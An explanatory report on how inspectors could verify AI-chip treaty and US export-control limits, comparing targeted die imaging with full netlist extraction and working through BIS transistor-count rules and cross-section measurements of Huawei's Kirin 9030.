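# Answering treaty questions about a chip: when imaging selected regions is enough and when a complete netlist is needed

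## What part of a chip can show, and what needs the whole

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon, called the die, that carries an electronic circuit. The manufacturer seals the die into a package with contacts on the outside. The processors that train and run large AI systems have some of the biggest dies in production, up to about 800 square millimetres, with tens of billions of transistors. The United States already restricts the export of such chips, and researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how many a country makes, restrict which designs its factories produce, or require built-in controls. An inspector checking compliance with such rules would eventually need to look inside a chip.

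In targeted analysis, the inspector images selected regions or layers of the die to answer a stated question. In full extraction, the inspector images every layer of the whole die and reconstructs its complete netlist, which lists all the circuit elements and the connections between them. Both methods normally ruin the chip, but full extraction takes millions of times as much imaging, so inspectors need to know which questions targeted analysis can answer. No AI agreement in force requires either method, so the evidence comes from export control enforcement, companies that take chips apart for paying customers, and hardware security research.

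### From transistor to floorplan

The basic element of a die is the transistor, a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. Designers rarely place transistors one at a time and instead use a library of standard cells, small ready-made layouts that each perform one logic function. An inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, takes two transistors. A NAND gate with two inputs takes four, and a flip-flop, which stores a single bit, takes about twenty. The cells share a common height so that design software can pack them side by side in long rows, and the same cell types appear millions of times across the die.

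A circuit that encrypts messages and a circuit that adds numbers therefore consist of the same parts. They differ in the mix of cells and, mainly, in the wiring, which lies in a stack of metal layers above the transistors. The wires are narrow in the lowest layers, where they join neighbouring cells, and wider in the higher layers, where they carry power, signals and the clock (the regular pulse that synchronises the circuit) over longer distances. Vertical metal plugs called vias connect adjacent layers. A modern processor has more than a dozen metal layers, and several dozen layers in total if the vias and transistors are included.

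The rows of cells form functional blocks, and the arrangement of the large blocks is the floorplan. The most noticeable feature of an AI processor's floorplan is usually the compute unit, a block that performs the chip's arithmetic and that the designer has copied many times. Arrays of on-chip memory lie around the compute units. The interfaces to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are along the chip's edges. HBM consists of stacks of memory placed beside the processor die and linked to it by a very wide connection.

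The designer sends all of this to the fab, the factory that makes the chip, in a layout file that describes the geometry of every layer. The fab makes masks from the file and shines light through them to print the same pattern on every die in the production run.

### What each view shows

The cheapest way to view a chip is to photograph the whole die at low magnification. An analyst removes the package, often strips some of the upper metal, and puts the die under an optical microscope. The photograph shows the die's outline and dimensions, the floorplan, the memory arrays and any large repeated blocks, but not the logic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts the transistor count of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, at 80 billion. Spread over 800 square millimetres, that is about a hundred transistors per square micrometre, so each one-micrometre pixel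 in a photograph would cover about a hundred transistors.

To see individual cells, an analyst needs an electron microscope and much smaller pixels. Five nanometres is a reasonable pixel size, because the narrowest wires on a recent leading-edge chip are roughly 15 nanometres across, or three pixels. A square millimetre then holds 40 billion pixels, and one layer of an 800-square-millimetre die holds 32 trillion. A single microscope recording ten million pixels a second would need 37 days of uninterrupted scanning to image that layer. An image of the transistor layer or the lowest metal layer at this resolution is enough to recognise which standard cell sits where. It does not establish what the cells compute together, because the wiring between them lies mostly in the layers above.

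To make a cross-section, an analyst cuts down through the chip's layers, usually with an ion beam, and images the exposed wall from the side. A picture less than a micrometre wide is enough to measure the shape of a transistor and the spacing between neighbouring transistors. These dimensions identify the process node, which is the chip's manufacturing generation. Manufacturers also give nodes marketing names such as "5 nanometre", but these no longer match any length on the die. A cross-section shows almost nothing about the chip's function.

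Full extraction requires imaging the whole of every layer at electron-microscope resolution. Software then has to recognise every cell and follow every wire to obtain the netlist. The table compares the amount of imaging, assuming thirty layers for full extraction.

| View | Area and pixel size | Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section | 0.8 by 0.8 micrometres, at 0.5 nm | 2.6 million |
| Whole die, low magnification | 800 mm², at 1 micrometre | 800 million |
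| One layer of the whole die | 800 mm², at 5 nm | 32 trillion |
| Every layer of the whole die | 30 × 800 mm², at 5 nm | 960 trillion |

The last figure is somewhat too high, because the wide wires of the upper layers tolerate coarser pixels. It still corresponds to about three years of imaging on the microscope that took 37 days to image one layer. More microscopes would reduce the time proportionally, but preparation is also difficult, because the analyst has to remove each layer evenly across the whole die without damaging the one beneath. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that repeated imaging and removal could in theory be used to inspect a chip's entire design, but that it is unclear whether this is feasible for the most advanced chips.

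### Four kinds of question

Which of these views an inspector needs depends on the logical form of the question. A treaty might contain four kinds of clause: a property uniform across the die, a count of large repeated blocks, the existence of one particular block, and a claim about everything on the die.

The process node is the standard example of a uniform property. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that defines "advanced computer chips" as those made on processes at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre node. A handful of cross-sections can show whether a die with billions of transistors meets that definition, because the whole die passes through the same sequence of manufacturing steps. A fab can't make one corner of it on a 7-nanometre process and the rest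 on a 28-nanometre one. Without that knowledge of manufacturing, images of a micrometre of the die would not support a conclusion about all of it. The analyst must also know where to cut, because memory arrays and the circuits that drive external connections use transistors with different dimensions from those in the dense logic. A package may hold several dies from different fabs, and each die needs its own cross-section.

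Counting compute units is harder in principle because it requires checking the whole die, but the units are so large that a low-magnification photograph is enough. The draft treaty measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents" and sets one H100 at a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824, the product of 989 trillion operations a second and a word length of 16 bits. A photograph can show the number of arithmetic units, which is one factor in operations a second, but not the clock frequency, which is another.

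An existence claim is a claim that a particular circuit is on the die. Several proposals for AI agreements would require chips to contain a block that meters computation or shuts the chip down when a licence expires. Ansari summarises a design by Petrie in which each such security block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. At the H100's average density, a block of 40,000 would occupy a square about 20 micrometres on a side, or one two-millionth of the die. Finding it without help would take a lot of work, but an operator (the state or company whose chips the inspector examines) who wants to prove that the block is there can give its coordinates. The inspector then has to record 16 million pixels per layer instead of the 32 trillion needed for the whole die. Once the inspector has found the circuit, no further image can disprove the claim, although whether the block is wired up so that it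 does its job is a separate question.

Finding nothing in the same search proves very little. If the inspector has imaged a tenth of the die and found no forbidden circuit, the circuit may be in the other nine tenths. Harack and colleagues describe this asymmetry for AI verification generally: a state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks one may take a lot of evidence of different kinds. They compare showing a lack to proof by exhaustion in logic, where the only way to establish a claim is to check every case.

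Verifying a universal claim about a die, such as "nothing is on the chip except the declared design" or "every compute unit sits behind a working limiter", requires imaging the whole die, because a single counterexample would refute the claim and any unimaged region could contain one. The resolution needed, and often the number of layers, depends on the smallest thing the inspector has to rule out. A low-magnification photograph settles the claim "there is no further compute unit", because a compute unit is large enough to see at that scale. The same photograph doesn't settle "there is no further circuit of 40,000 transistors". Such a circuit covers only about 400 pixels, and because it consists of ordinary standard cells in ordinary rows, those pixels look much like their surroundings.

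### Complete coverage or a statistical bound

An inspector who can't image everything can still image a random sample of places and state how large a violation the sample could have missed. If a fraction *f* of the places on a die violates the rule and the inspector examines *n* places at random, the chance that all of them look clean is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When 1% of the places on the die are in violation, the chance that 300 random places all look clean is 5%. So 300 clean results let the inspector say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the places are in violation, provided the operator could not foresee which places the inspector would pick.

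How useful such a bound is depends on how much of the die a cheater needs to change. Petrie's design would scatter 10,000 security blocks over the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic. An operator who wanted most of the chip to run without a licence would have to leave out or disable a large share of them, and a few hundred randomly placed images would almost certainly expose that. Random sampling is much less likely to find a single hidden circuit. If the die is divided into two million square tiles, each 20 micrometres on a side, and the circuit fits into one of them, 300 random tiles have a 0.015% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to image 95% of the tiles, so sampling would save very little work.

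An accounting argument falls between the two. Harack and colleagues point out that when a key input is finite, the more of it the operator can account for, the less is left for hidden use. They have computing power in mind, but the area of a die is also finite. If an inspector has matched 99% of an 800-square-millimetre die to declared functions, 8 square millimetres remain, which is too little for a substantial number of additional compute units but enough for 20,000 circuits the size of Petrie's block.

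Everything so far concerns one die, but an agreement would usually cover a whole production run. The inspector then has to establish a second universal claim, about every chip in the run, and those chips must stay intact because their owners want to use them. Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive technique for imaging an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. Even dozens of clean samples would not guarantee that the other chips are free of back doors. Dies made from one set of masks carry the same pattern, which gives some reassurance, but the inspector would have to know that the fab used only one set and that nobody altered the chips afterwards. Harack and colleagues qualify their conclusion in a footnote, noting that random inspection may constrain an operator who has to modify a large share of the hardware to gain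 anything. It fails where one altered chip inside a trusted cluster is enough to access everyone's data.

### What proposals for AI agreements ask of fabs and chips

The existing proposals are ambitious when measured against these four kinds. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists fab inspections to confirm that a plant makes no more than a maximum number of chips, or makes only authorised designs. It also lists checks that new chips have the required control mechanisms, built to specification. Stock-keeping and cameras can verify the number of chips. The presence of a mechanism is an existence claim, which targeted analysis can handle. Verifying "only authorised designs" takes the most work if it means that each die must match its approved layout in every detail. It takes much less if it means that the plant must not make some other product altogether,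 which a quick look at the floorplan would reveal.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) would likewise have inspectors determine how many chips a fab produces and check a sample, possibly taken partway through production, against any agreed hardware rules. A half-finished wafer is easier to examine because the transistors and lowest wires still lie near the surface, with no upper metal to strip away. But the missing layers hold the rest of the wiring, which the fab could still change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) would have inspectors first review the designs themselves, then confirm that a few randomly selected chips implement them. This fits the way masks work, but the objection from Harack and colleagues about all the chips that nobody opened still applies.

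Other proposals address tampering after a chip leaves the factory. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), inspectors specify a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers, the data centre operator provides access to those chips, and the inspectors check them for tampering. Some of these visits would take place soon after production. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a narrower version, in which inspections could be limited to randomly chosen chips or racks and to whether anyone has interfered with their remote monitoring features.

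*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) is the most recent work on chip production. It traces possible attacks from design through to manufacturing, evaluates the existing countermeasures, and concludes that no single technique protects sufficiently. It recommends several layers of defence, with the strongest assurance reserved for the chips and workflows where a successful attack would do most harm. Given the cost of full extraction, some prioritisation of this kind looks unavoidable. The paper also suggests neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving ways of sharing data to address the industry's secrecy.

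That secrecy is itself a reason to prefer targeted analysis where it suffices. Harack and colleagues expect the leading foundries and chip designers, and their governments, to resist any inspection of production that could expose trade secrets. Reconstructing a complete netlist gives an inspector the circuit's design, while measuring a cross-section gives some dimensions of the manufacturing process. The foundry may also guard those dimensions, but commercial laboratories can obtain them from any chip on the open market.

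Readiness depends on whether inspectors only need to enter a facility or must also open up its chips. Ansari's survey rates on-site inspection of data centres and fabs as deployable now. But it also cites a framework by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level of assurance includes destructive testing of hardware samples, and they call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note that inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could weigh and sometimes X-ray the vehicles that left a factory, whereas a chip's function and capabilities are hard to discern from the outside. They think that today's AI chips would be recognisable by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, and targeted analysis can look for both. Article VI of their draft provides for monitoring from fabrication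 onwards but leaves the methods to an annex that has not been written.

None of these provisions is binding. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. In April 2026, Ansari placed international proposals on computing hardware "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage".

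## US export rules: how the wording of a limit decides what must be measured

Since October 2022 the US Department of Commerce has restricted exports of AI chips to China and other countries by setting numerical limits, at first on performance and later also on transistor count, memory density and bandwidth. These limits are the closest existing equivalent to those a treaty might contain. Companies usually show that a chip is under a limit by signing a statement, and in one case by sending samples to a laboratory, so the rules do not require anyone to image a die. But each limit is worded precisely enough to work out what an inspector who did not trust the company would have to measure.

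### From performance to transistor count

The central performance limit covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the advanced logic dies in square millimetres. TPP is twice the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition), in trillions a second, times the bit length of the inputs, summed over all the processing units on the chip. The formula doubles the rate because datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. A chip whose datasheet lists 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second therefore has a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 has a TPP of 15,824.

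A foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, has trouble applying such a limit. In October 2023 the department told foundries to treat an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign that the export probably needed a licence. This test turned out to be too lenient. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), noted that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the performance limit and that customers might misstate what their chips could do. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire another company to package it into a product that exceeded the limit.

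Examining the design would not reliably have exposed this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse a customer's design file, and performance can be hard to judge from the file anyway. The bureau did not elaborate, but to calculate a TPP from the shapes in a layout file, an engineer would have to find the arithmetic units, work out which number formats they accept and how many operations they complete per clock cycle, and multiply by a clock frequency that the file does not determine.

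The bureau decided that controls would work better if they used "verifiable technical metrics such as node", which the foundry knows immediately, and transistor count, which the foundry and the packaging company can work out together. Under the January 2025 rule, foundries and packaging companies must start by presuming that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. A chip is "advanced" if it is made at a process node of 16/14 nanometres or below, or if it uses non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it.

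The rule gave companies three ways to overcome the presumption. A chip designer that the bureau had approved, or that met certain conditions for "authorized" status, could attest to the chip's TPP and performance density. The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Intel. For other designers' chips, one of 24 approved packaging companies could attest to the transistor count, or the foundry could do so if it packaged the chip itself outside Macau, China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau accepted performance figures from designers it trusted, and for everyone else it relied on the transistor count, which another company could check.

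### Counting transistors with a ruler

The quantity in question is the "aggregated approximated transistor count". For a single die, the approximated count is the transistor density multiplied by the die's area in square millimetres. Density here means the number of transistors that the die's process can fit into a square millimetre, whether or not the designer used all that room. The aggregated count is the sum of these products over "each 'applicable advanced logic integrated circuit' die within the final package" that comes from a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or has non-planar transistors. In symbols:

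N = d₁A₁ + d₂A₂ + … + dₙAₙ

where Aᵢ is the area of the i-th qualifying die and dᵢ is the density its process allows.

An attestation that N is below 30 billion overcomes the presumption. If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The text gives no figure for 2028.

If a process allows about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, a single die reaches 30 billion transistors at an area of 265 square millimetres, about a third of the H100's size. It reaches 35 billion at 310 square millimetres and 40 billion at 354. An inspector therefore needs only the die's area and the density of its process, which can be calculated from dimensions measured on a few cross-sections, as was done for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. The density estimate rarely needs to be very precise. If it could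 be off by 10% either way, the 30-billion limit would fall somewhere between 241 and 295 square millimetres, and the inspector could still tell whether a die outside that range was above or below the limit.

The result is an upper estimate. At the same density, an 800-square-millimetre die would be estimated to have 90 billion transistors, whereas the H100, which is about that size, has 80 billion. According to a technical note in the rule, the product may be much higher than the true count, but a foundry can be confident that a die is below the limit if even this figure is. For borderline cases, the foundry may estimate the number of transistors directly by running standard design verification tools on the layout file. A treaty inspector could sensibly work in the same order, clearing most chips with two easy measurements and asking for the layout file only when a chip is close to the limit.

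Because the count is aggregated, the inspector has to examine the finished package. A die of 140 square millimetres has an approximated count of 15.8 billion, well below the limit, but two of them in one package total 31.6 billion, which is above it. Measuring a bare die at the foundry would miss this. Memory dies and flat-transistor logic dies from older processes are excluded from the sum, so the inspector has to know which process made each logic die in the package. Opening the package is enough to show whether it contains any HBM.

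The rule also contains a drafting error of a kind that treaty authors need to avoid. One paragraph requires companies to presume that a chip is controlled if its count is *below* 30 billion, which contradicts the rest of the rule. The explanatory text uses "exceeding", which is evidently what was meant. In February 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a correction for a different mistake, a licence table that had excepted the category of chips the rule was about. The Bureau reprinted the paragraph in that correction without changing "below".

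### One memory limit in three versions

The January 2025 rule also redefined advanced DRAM, the type of memory chip stacked to make HBM. The definition helps determine which memory factories face restrictions on US equipment and assistance. BIS has expressed the limit in three ways.

| Date | Limits for advanced DRAM |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Half-pitch of 18 nm or below |
| December 2024 | Cell area below 0.0019 µm²; density above 0.288 gigabits per mm² |
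| January 2025 | Cell area below 0.0026 µm²; density above 0.20 gigabits per mm²; more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory array. To make the 18-nanometre figure more concrete, the bureau took the corresponding values from an industry roadmap, which gave a cell area of 0.00194 square micrometres, or six times the square of 18 nanometres. But the roadmap described a theoretical model, and the bureau found that 18-nanometre-generation DRAM in production had larger cells and lower densities. The December limits therefore missed some of the factories it had meant to cover. The new cell area corresponds to a half-pitch of nearly 21 nanometres by the same formula. The February 2025 correction did not change any of the three January values.

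Treaty drafters should take measurements from real chips before fixing a number. The rule still defines the 16/14-nanometre node for logic using a figure from the roadmap's 2016 edition, which could cause the same problem. The alternative criterion, non-planar transistors, is safer because an analyst can see a transistor's shape in a cross-section without consulting a roadmap.

A DRAM chip counts as advanced if it crosses any one of the three January 2025 limits, which cover cell area, memory density and the number of through-silicon vias. An inspector can therefore stop at the first limit the chip crosses, but has to check all three to clear it. Cell area is the spacing of the array's lines in one direction multiplied by their spacing in the other, and an image of a few cells is enough to measure it because the array repeats. Density requires the chip's storage capacity and its outer dimensions.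 For a stack, the rule divides the capacity of all the dies by the footprint of the stack, or of the package if there is one. Eight dies with 0.03 gigabits per square millimetre each would therefore exceed the limit of 0.20 once they were stacked. Counting through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that pass through a die so that others can sit on top of it, requires imaging the whole die, but the vias are wide enough to see at low magnification.

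### Limits on speed

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again set limits on performance, this time to decide how officials review export applications. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers applications to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less capable chips from the United States to China and Macau. These applications had faced a presumption of denial, but now receive case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the exporter meets a list of conditions. Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined rate at which the chip can exchange data with its memory. It includes both HBM inside the package and memory chips outside it, but excludes remote memory whose traffic already counts towards the chip's interconnect bandwidth.

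Both numbers depend on how fast the chip runs, so counts from an image of the die, such as those for Nvidia's Hopper chips, are not enough. A chip with exactly the H100's circuits would cross the TPP limit if its clock ran a third faster than the speed used to calculate the official figure, yet the two dies would look identical under a microscope.

For these limits the bureau requires a test of working chips. Before any shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm the technical capabilities stated in the licence application, including TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory inside the package. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not be controlled by a company from China or another arms-embargoed country, hold a financial stake in any party to the sale, or earn anything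 from the export beyond its testing fee. It can test a representative sample that it chooses itself. The exporter must send the laboratory's certificate to the bureau before shipping.

Unlike imaging, this kind of test leaves the chip fit for sale. Letting the laboratory choose the chips also stops the exporter from setting aside a few compliant ones for testing. But the rule does not fix a sample size. Even if 300 randomly chosen chips all tested within the limit, about 1% of the batch could still exceed it. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by the time of the rule, according to Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*, and 1% of 2 million is 20,000 chips.

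A harder problem is that running a chip establishes only a minimum for its performance. A sample that reaches a TPP of 22,000 on the test bench has failed, but one that reaches 15,000 may still be capable of more, because a manufacturer can lower the clock speed or switch off some compute units in a way that somebody could later reverse. The laboratory has to certify that the capabilities are "at or below" those in the application, which is a claim about everything the chip could do. The legal definition partly avoids this difficulty by taking the peak rate to be the highest value the manufacturer advertises. That works for Nvidia, which wants customers to know how fast its chips are, but an operator with something to hide would advertise a lower rate. An inspector would therefore do well to combine the test with a count of the compute units on the die, including any that were inactive during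 the test.

### Chips on the wrong side of the line

The obvious objection to the transistor count is that it doesn't measure what a chip can compute, which is the actual concern. A large phone or network processor may have far more transistors than a small but efficient AI chip.

The H100 shows how the 30-billion-transistor limit could let through chips that reach the performance limits. It has a TPP of about 198 per billion transistors. A smaller chip with the same proportion of arithmetic circuits would reach the TPP limit of 4,800 with 24 billion transistors. With 8 billion, it would reach a TPP of 1,600, and its performance density of about 20 would be far above the 5.92 limit. A foundry could truthfully attest that either chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless considered it "very unlikely" that a package below the transistor limit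 would be an advanced AI chip. It may be right in practice, because memory interfaces and other supporting circuits do not shrink in step with the arithmetic circuits, but the margin is not large. The bureau had already run into this problem with its original performance limits, which it tightened in October 2023 after learning that chips just outside them were nearly as good for training AI models.

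The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained of the opposite error, rules that are too broad. Its members account for more than 99% of the US industry's revenue and stand to lose sales under such rules. It asked the bureau to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they are unlikely to be useful for AI training. By the H100's proportions, a 10-billion-transistor chip could have a TPP of nearly 2,000, which would bring it under the performance rules if it was meant for data centres. The association seems to have anticipated this, because it offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as a direct link to another die.

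The association also asked for exemptions for test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process, and for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of prototypes. These wafers usually yield only a few hundred dies of each design, which the association argued is too few for AI work. It also argued that each die's transistor count is fixed once the foundry has cut up the wafer. This second argument is weak because the limit applies to the package, and a customer can put several dies into one. The argument about quantity is better. The association's fallback proposal, a cap of 600 bare dies or ten wafers for each customer on a production run, would be easy to check by counting.

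The association also asked for dummy transistors to be left out of the count. Designers add these non-working transistors so that etching and polishing proceed evenly across the die. The technical note mentions "both active and passive" transistors, which may or may not settle whether a foundry counting from the layout file should include dummies. An inspector without that file can calculate the total, dummies included, from two simple measurements, transistor density and die area. Excluding the dummies would take millions of small measurements, because the inspector would have to find out which transistors are connected to anything. This would require imaging the contacts and lowest wires across the whole die, or at least in enough random places to estimate the share of dummies.

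The association also pointed out that a packaging company has to attest to a "final packaged" chip before the foundry has sent it anything to package, so the company can only describe a plan. An inspector who measured the finished chip would avoid this problem, but would discover a violation only after someone had made the chip.

These errors are tolerable because a high transistor count leads only to a presumption, and the foundry can still apply for a licence. BIS expected the rule to produce 375 additional licence applications a year. A treaty that banned outright any chip above a certain count would need a much more accurate measure, or a similar way for the maker of a misclassified chip to appeal with better evidence.

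### Which rules remain in force

The foundry rule remained in effect after the change of administration in January 2025, and was still in effect in mid-2026 according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). By then the government had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader licensing scheme also from January 2025. From 13 April 2026, "authorized" designers were also due to need approval by application, and their status would last only 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December.

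A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also narrowed the ways foundries and packaging companies can overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, a low transistor count may no longer be enough to overcome the presumption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers, among others, cannot obtain authorized status and need to be on the approved list. Neither law firm lists the performance thresholds, the DRAM limits or the H200 testing policy among the main changes, so these appear to be unchanged. The rule is interim, and public comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's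 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The November rule also introduced a limit that no one could check by examining a die. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s. To verify compliance, an inspector would have to know which chips the data centre contains, how many there are, and who is using them.

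## Huawei's Kirin 9030: finding the process node from a few cross-sections

A limit on the process node is only useful if an inspector can determine the node without relying on the manufacturer. Commercial laboratories have done this repeatedly with phone processors that Huawei designs and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes. An AI agreement would be unlikely to restrict phone chips, but an AI processor made on the same process would have the same basic dimensions.

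In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new processor, the Kirin 9000S. After 24 hours of analysis, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart for paying customers, reported initial findings that the chip was more advanced than those made with SMIC's 14-nanometre process but had larger features than 5-nanometre chips. The analysts then measured the spacing of the transistors and lower wires and concluded that SMIC had used a 7-nanometre process called N+2.

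The same question arose in late 2025 with the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. Some observers guessed a 5-nanometre process, others a 6-nanometre process or an improved N+2. The most detailed public measurements come from Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, the first public report from a new teardown laboratory at the research firm SemiAnalysis. They describe the process as N+3, the third generation of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology. For comparison, they cut up the Helio G99, a budget phone processor that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes for MediaTek on its N6 process. The Kirin die measures about 140 square millimetres and the Helio die only about 29, but this difference doesn't affect the comparison, which concerns structures a few dozen nanometres across.

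### Two directions of cut

In both chips, current flows through fins, which are thin upright walls of silicon. The fins run parallel, and the gates cross them at right angles. Fin pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring fins, and gate pitch is the same measurement for gates.

The rows of standard cells run in the same direction as the fins. A cell's width is a whole number of gate pitches, and its height is the distance across the row, measured along the surface of the die. The wires above the cells alternate between two directions from layer to layer. Wires in the lowest metal layer, M0, run along the fins and connect points within a cell. Wires in M1 run along the gates, and wires in M2 run along the fins again.

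A cut across the fins exposes the ends of the fins and of the M0 and M2 wires, so an analyst can measure the spacing of each. The same image shows the cell height, because a wide power wire marks the top and bottom edge of every cell. But the gates and M1 wires run parallel to this cut, so it shows at most one of each, and the analyst cannot measure the distance to the next. Measuring gate pitch and M1 pitch therefore requires a second cut at right angles to the first. The angle has to be accurate, since a cut that is 10 degrees off makes every spacing look 1.5% too large.

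Ahmad and Wagner imaged these cuts with a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a very thin slice of the chip. Many of their images are 562.5 nanometres wide, enough to show nearly two and a half cell heights in one direction or about ten gates in the other.

| Dimension (nm) | Cut | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | Across the fins | 30–32 | 34 |
| Cell height | Across the fins | 228 | 240 |
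| M0 pitch | Across the fins | 32.5 | about 40 |
| M2 pitch | Across the fins | 40 | about 40 |
| Gate pitch | Across the gates | 57 | 57 |
| M1 pitch | Across the gates | 38 | 57 |
| M3 pitch | Across the gates | 44 | 40 |

Some of these measurements can be checked against each other. N+3 has three M1 wires for every two gates, so three M1 pitches should span the same distance as two gate pitches. They do, since three times 38 nm and two times 57 nm are both 114 nm. If either measurement were badly wrong, the totals wouldn't match. The cell height was also the same in all three types of processor core on the Kirin die.

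### Why a small sample is enough

The lines on these chips are too close together for ordinary lithography to print in one exposure. The fab prints coarser guide lines, deposits a thin film on both sides of each, and removes the guides, which leaves two lines for every one it printed. Repeating the process leaves four. The film forms over the whole wafer at once, and its thickness helps set the spacing of the lines, so fins in the graphics processor are on the same grid as fins in the main processor.

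All the standard cells in a library have the same height, but a process can have more than one library. N6 has a high-density library with two fins per transistor and a high-performance library with three, whose larger cells drive more current. Ahmad and Wagner found the high-density cells in the processor core they examined on the Helio G99, and found only one library on the Kirin 9030. On a chip that uses both types of library, an inspector who cut only through high-performance cells would underestimate the density the process allows.

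The upper wires are much less useful for identifying a node because their spacing and number depend on the design. On the Helio G99, the wires are already 850 nanometres apart in M9, while on the larger and faster Kirin 9030 they are at most 148 nanometres apart up to M11.

### From gate pitch and cell height to transistor density

To compare processes, Ahmad and Wagner convert the dimensions into a density, using a formula that Intel's Mark Bohr revived in 2017. As Bohr, in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, explains, multiplying gate pitch by metal pitch ignores the design of the cells. Dividing a chip's total transistor count by its area does not isolate the process either, because the result depends on how much memory the chip has and how fast the designers wanted it to run. The formula instead takes two common cells, a small one and a large one, and averages their densities:

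D = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop ÷ its area)

A scan flip-flop is a flip-flop with extra transistors for testing the chip after manufacture. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reflect the mix of small and large cells in typical designs.

The analyst can calculate the areas from the gate pitch, the cell height and the number of gate pitches each cell occupies. *Leading Edge Logic Comparison* (Jones, 2018) gives a width of three gate pitches for a two-input NAND gate and 19 for a scan flip-flop. These widths apply if a single diffusion break, a narrow insulating gap, separates neighbouring cells, as it does in both N+3 and N6.

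For N+3, the NAND gate is 3 × 57 = 171 nanometres wide and 228 nanometres high, so its area is 38,988 square nanometres, or about 0.0390 square micrometres. It contains four transistors, which gives a density of 102.6 transistors per square micrometre, or 102.6 million per square millimetre. Multiplying by the weight of 0.6 gives 61.6 million.

The flip-flop is 19 × 57 = 1,083 nanometres wide and has an area of 0.2469 square micrometres. Its 32 transistors give a density of 129.6 million per square millimetre, which the weight of 0.4 reduces to 51.8 million. The two terms add up to 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, the figure Ahmad and Wagner publish. For N6, changing the cell height from 228 to 240 nanometres gives 107.7 million, which also matches their figure. The 5% difference comes entirely from the cell height, because the gate pitch is the same on both chips.

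The result depends on how many transistors the flip-flop is assumed to have. Jones uses 36, which would raise the result for N+3 to 119.9 million, a slightly larger change than switching from N6 to N+3 makes. A count of 32 reproduces both of Ahmad and Wagner's results, as well as their estimates for two possible future SMIC processes. It also gives 100.3 million for Intel's 10-nanometre process, close to WikiChip's 100.76 million. A treaty that limited density would have to specify the transistor count along with the formula.

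The type of diffusion break matters even more. A double break makes each cell one gate pitch wider, so the same dimensions would give a density of only 95.4 million. An inspector can look for the break in a cut across the gates.

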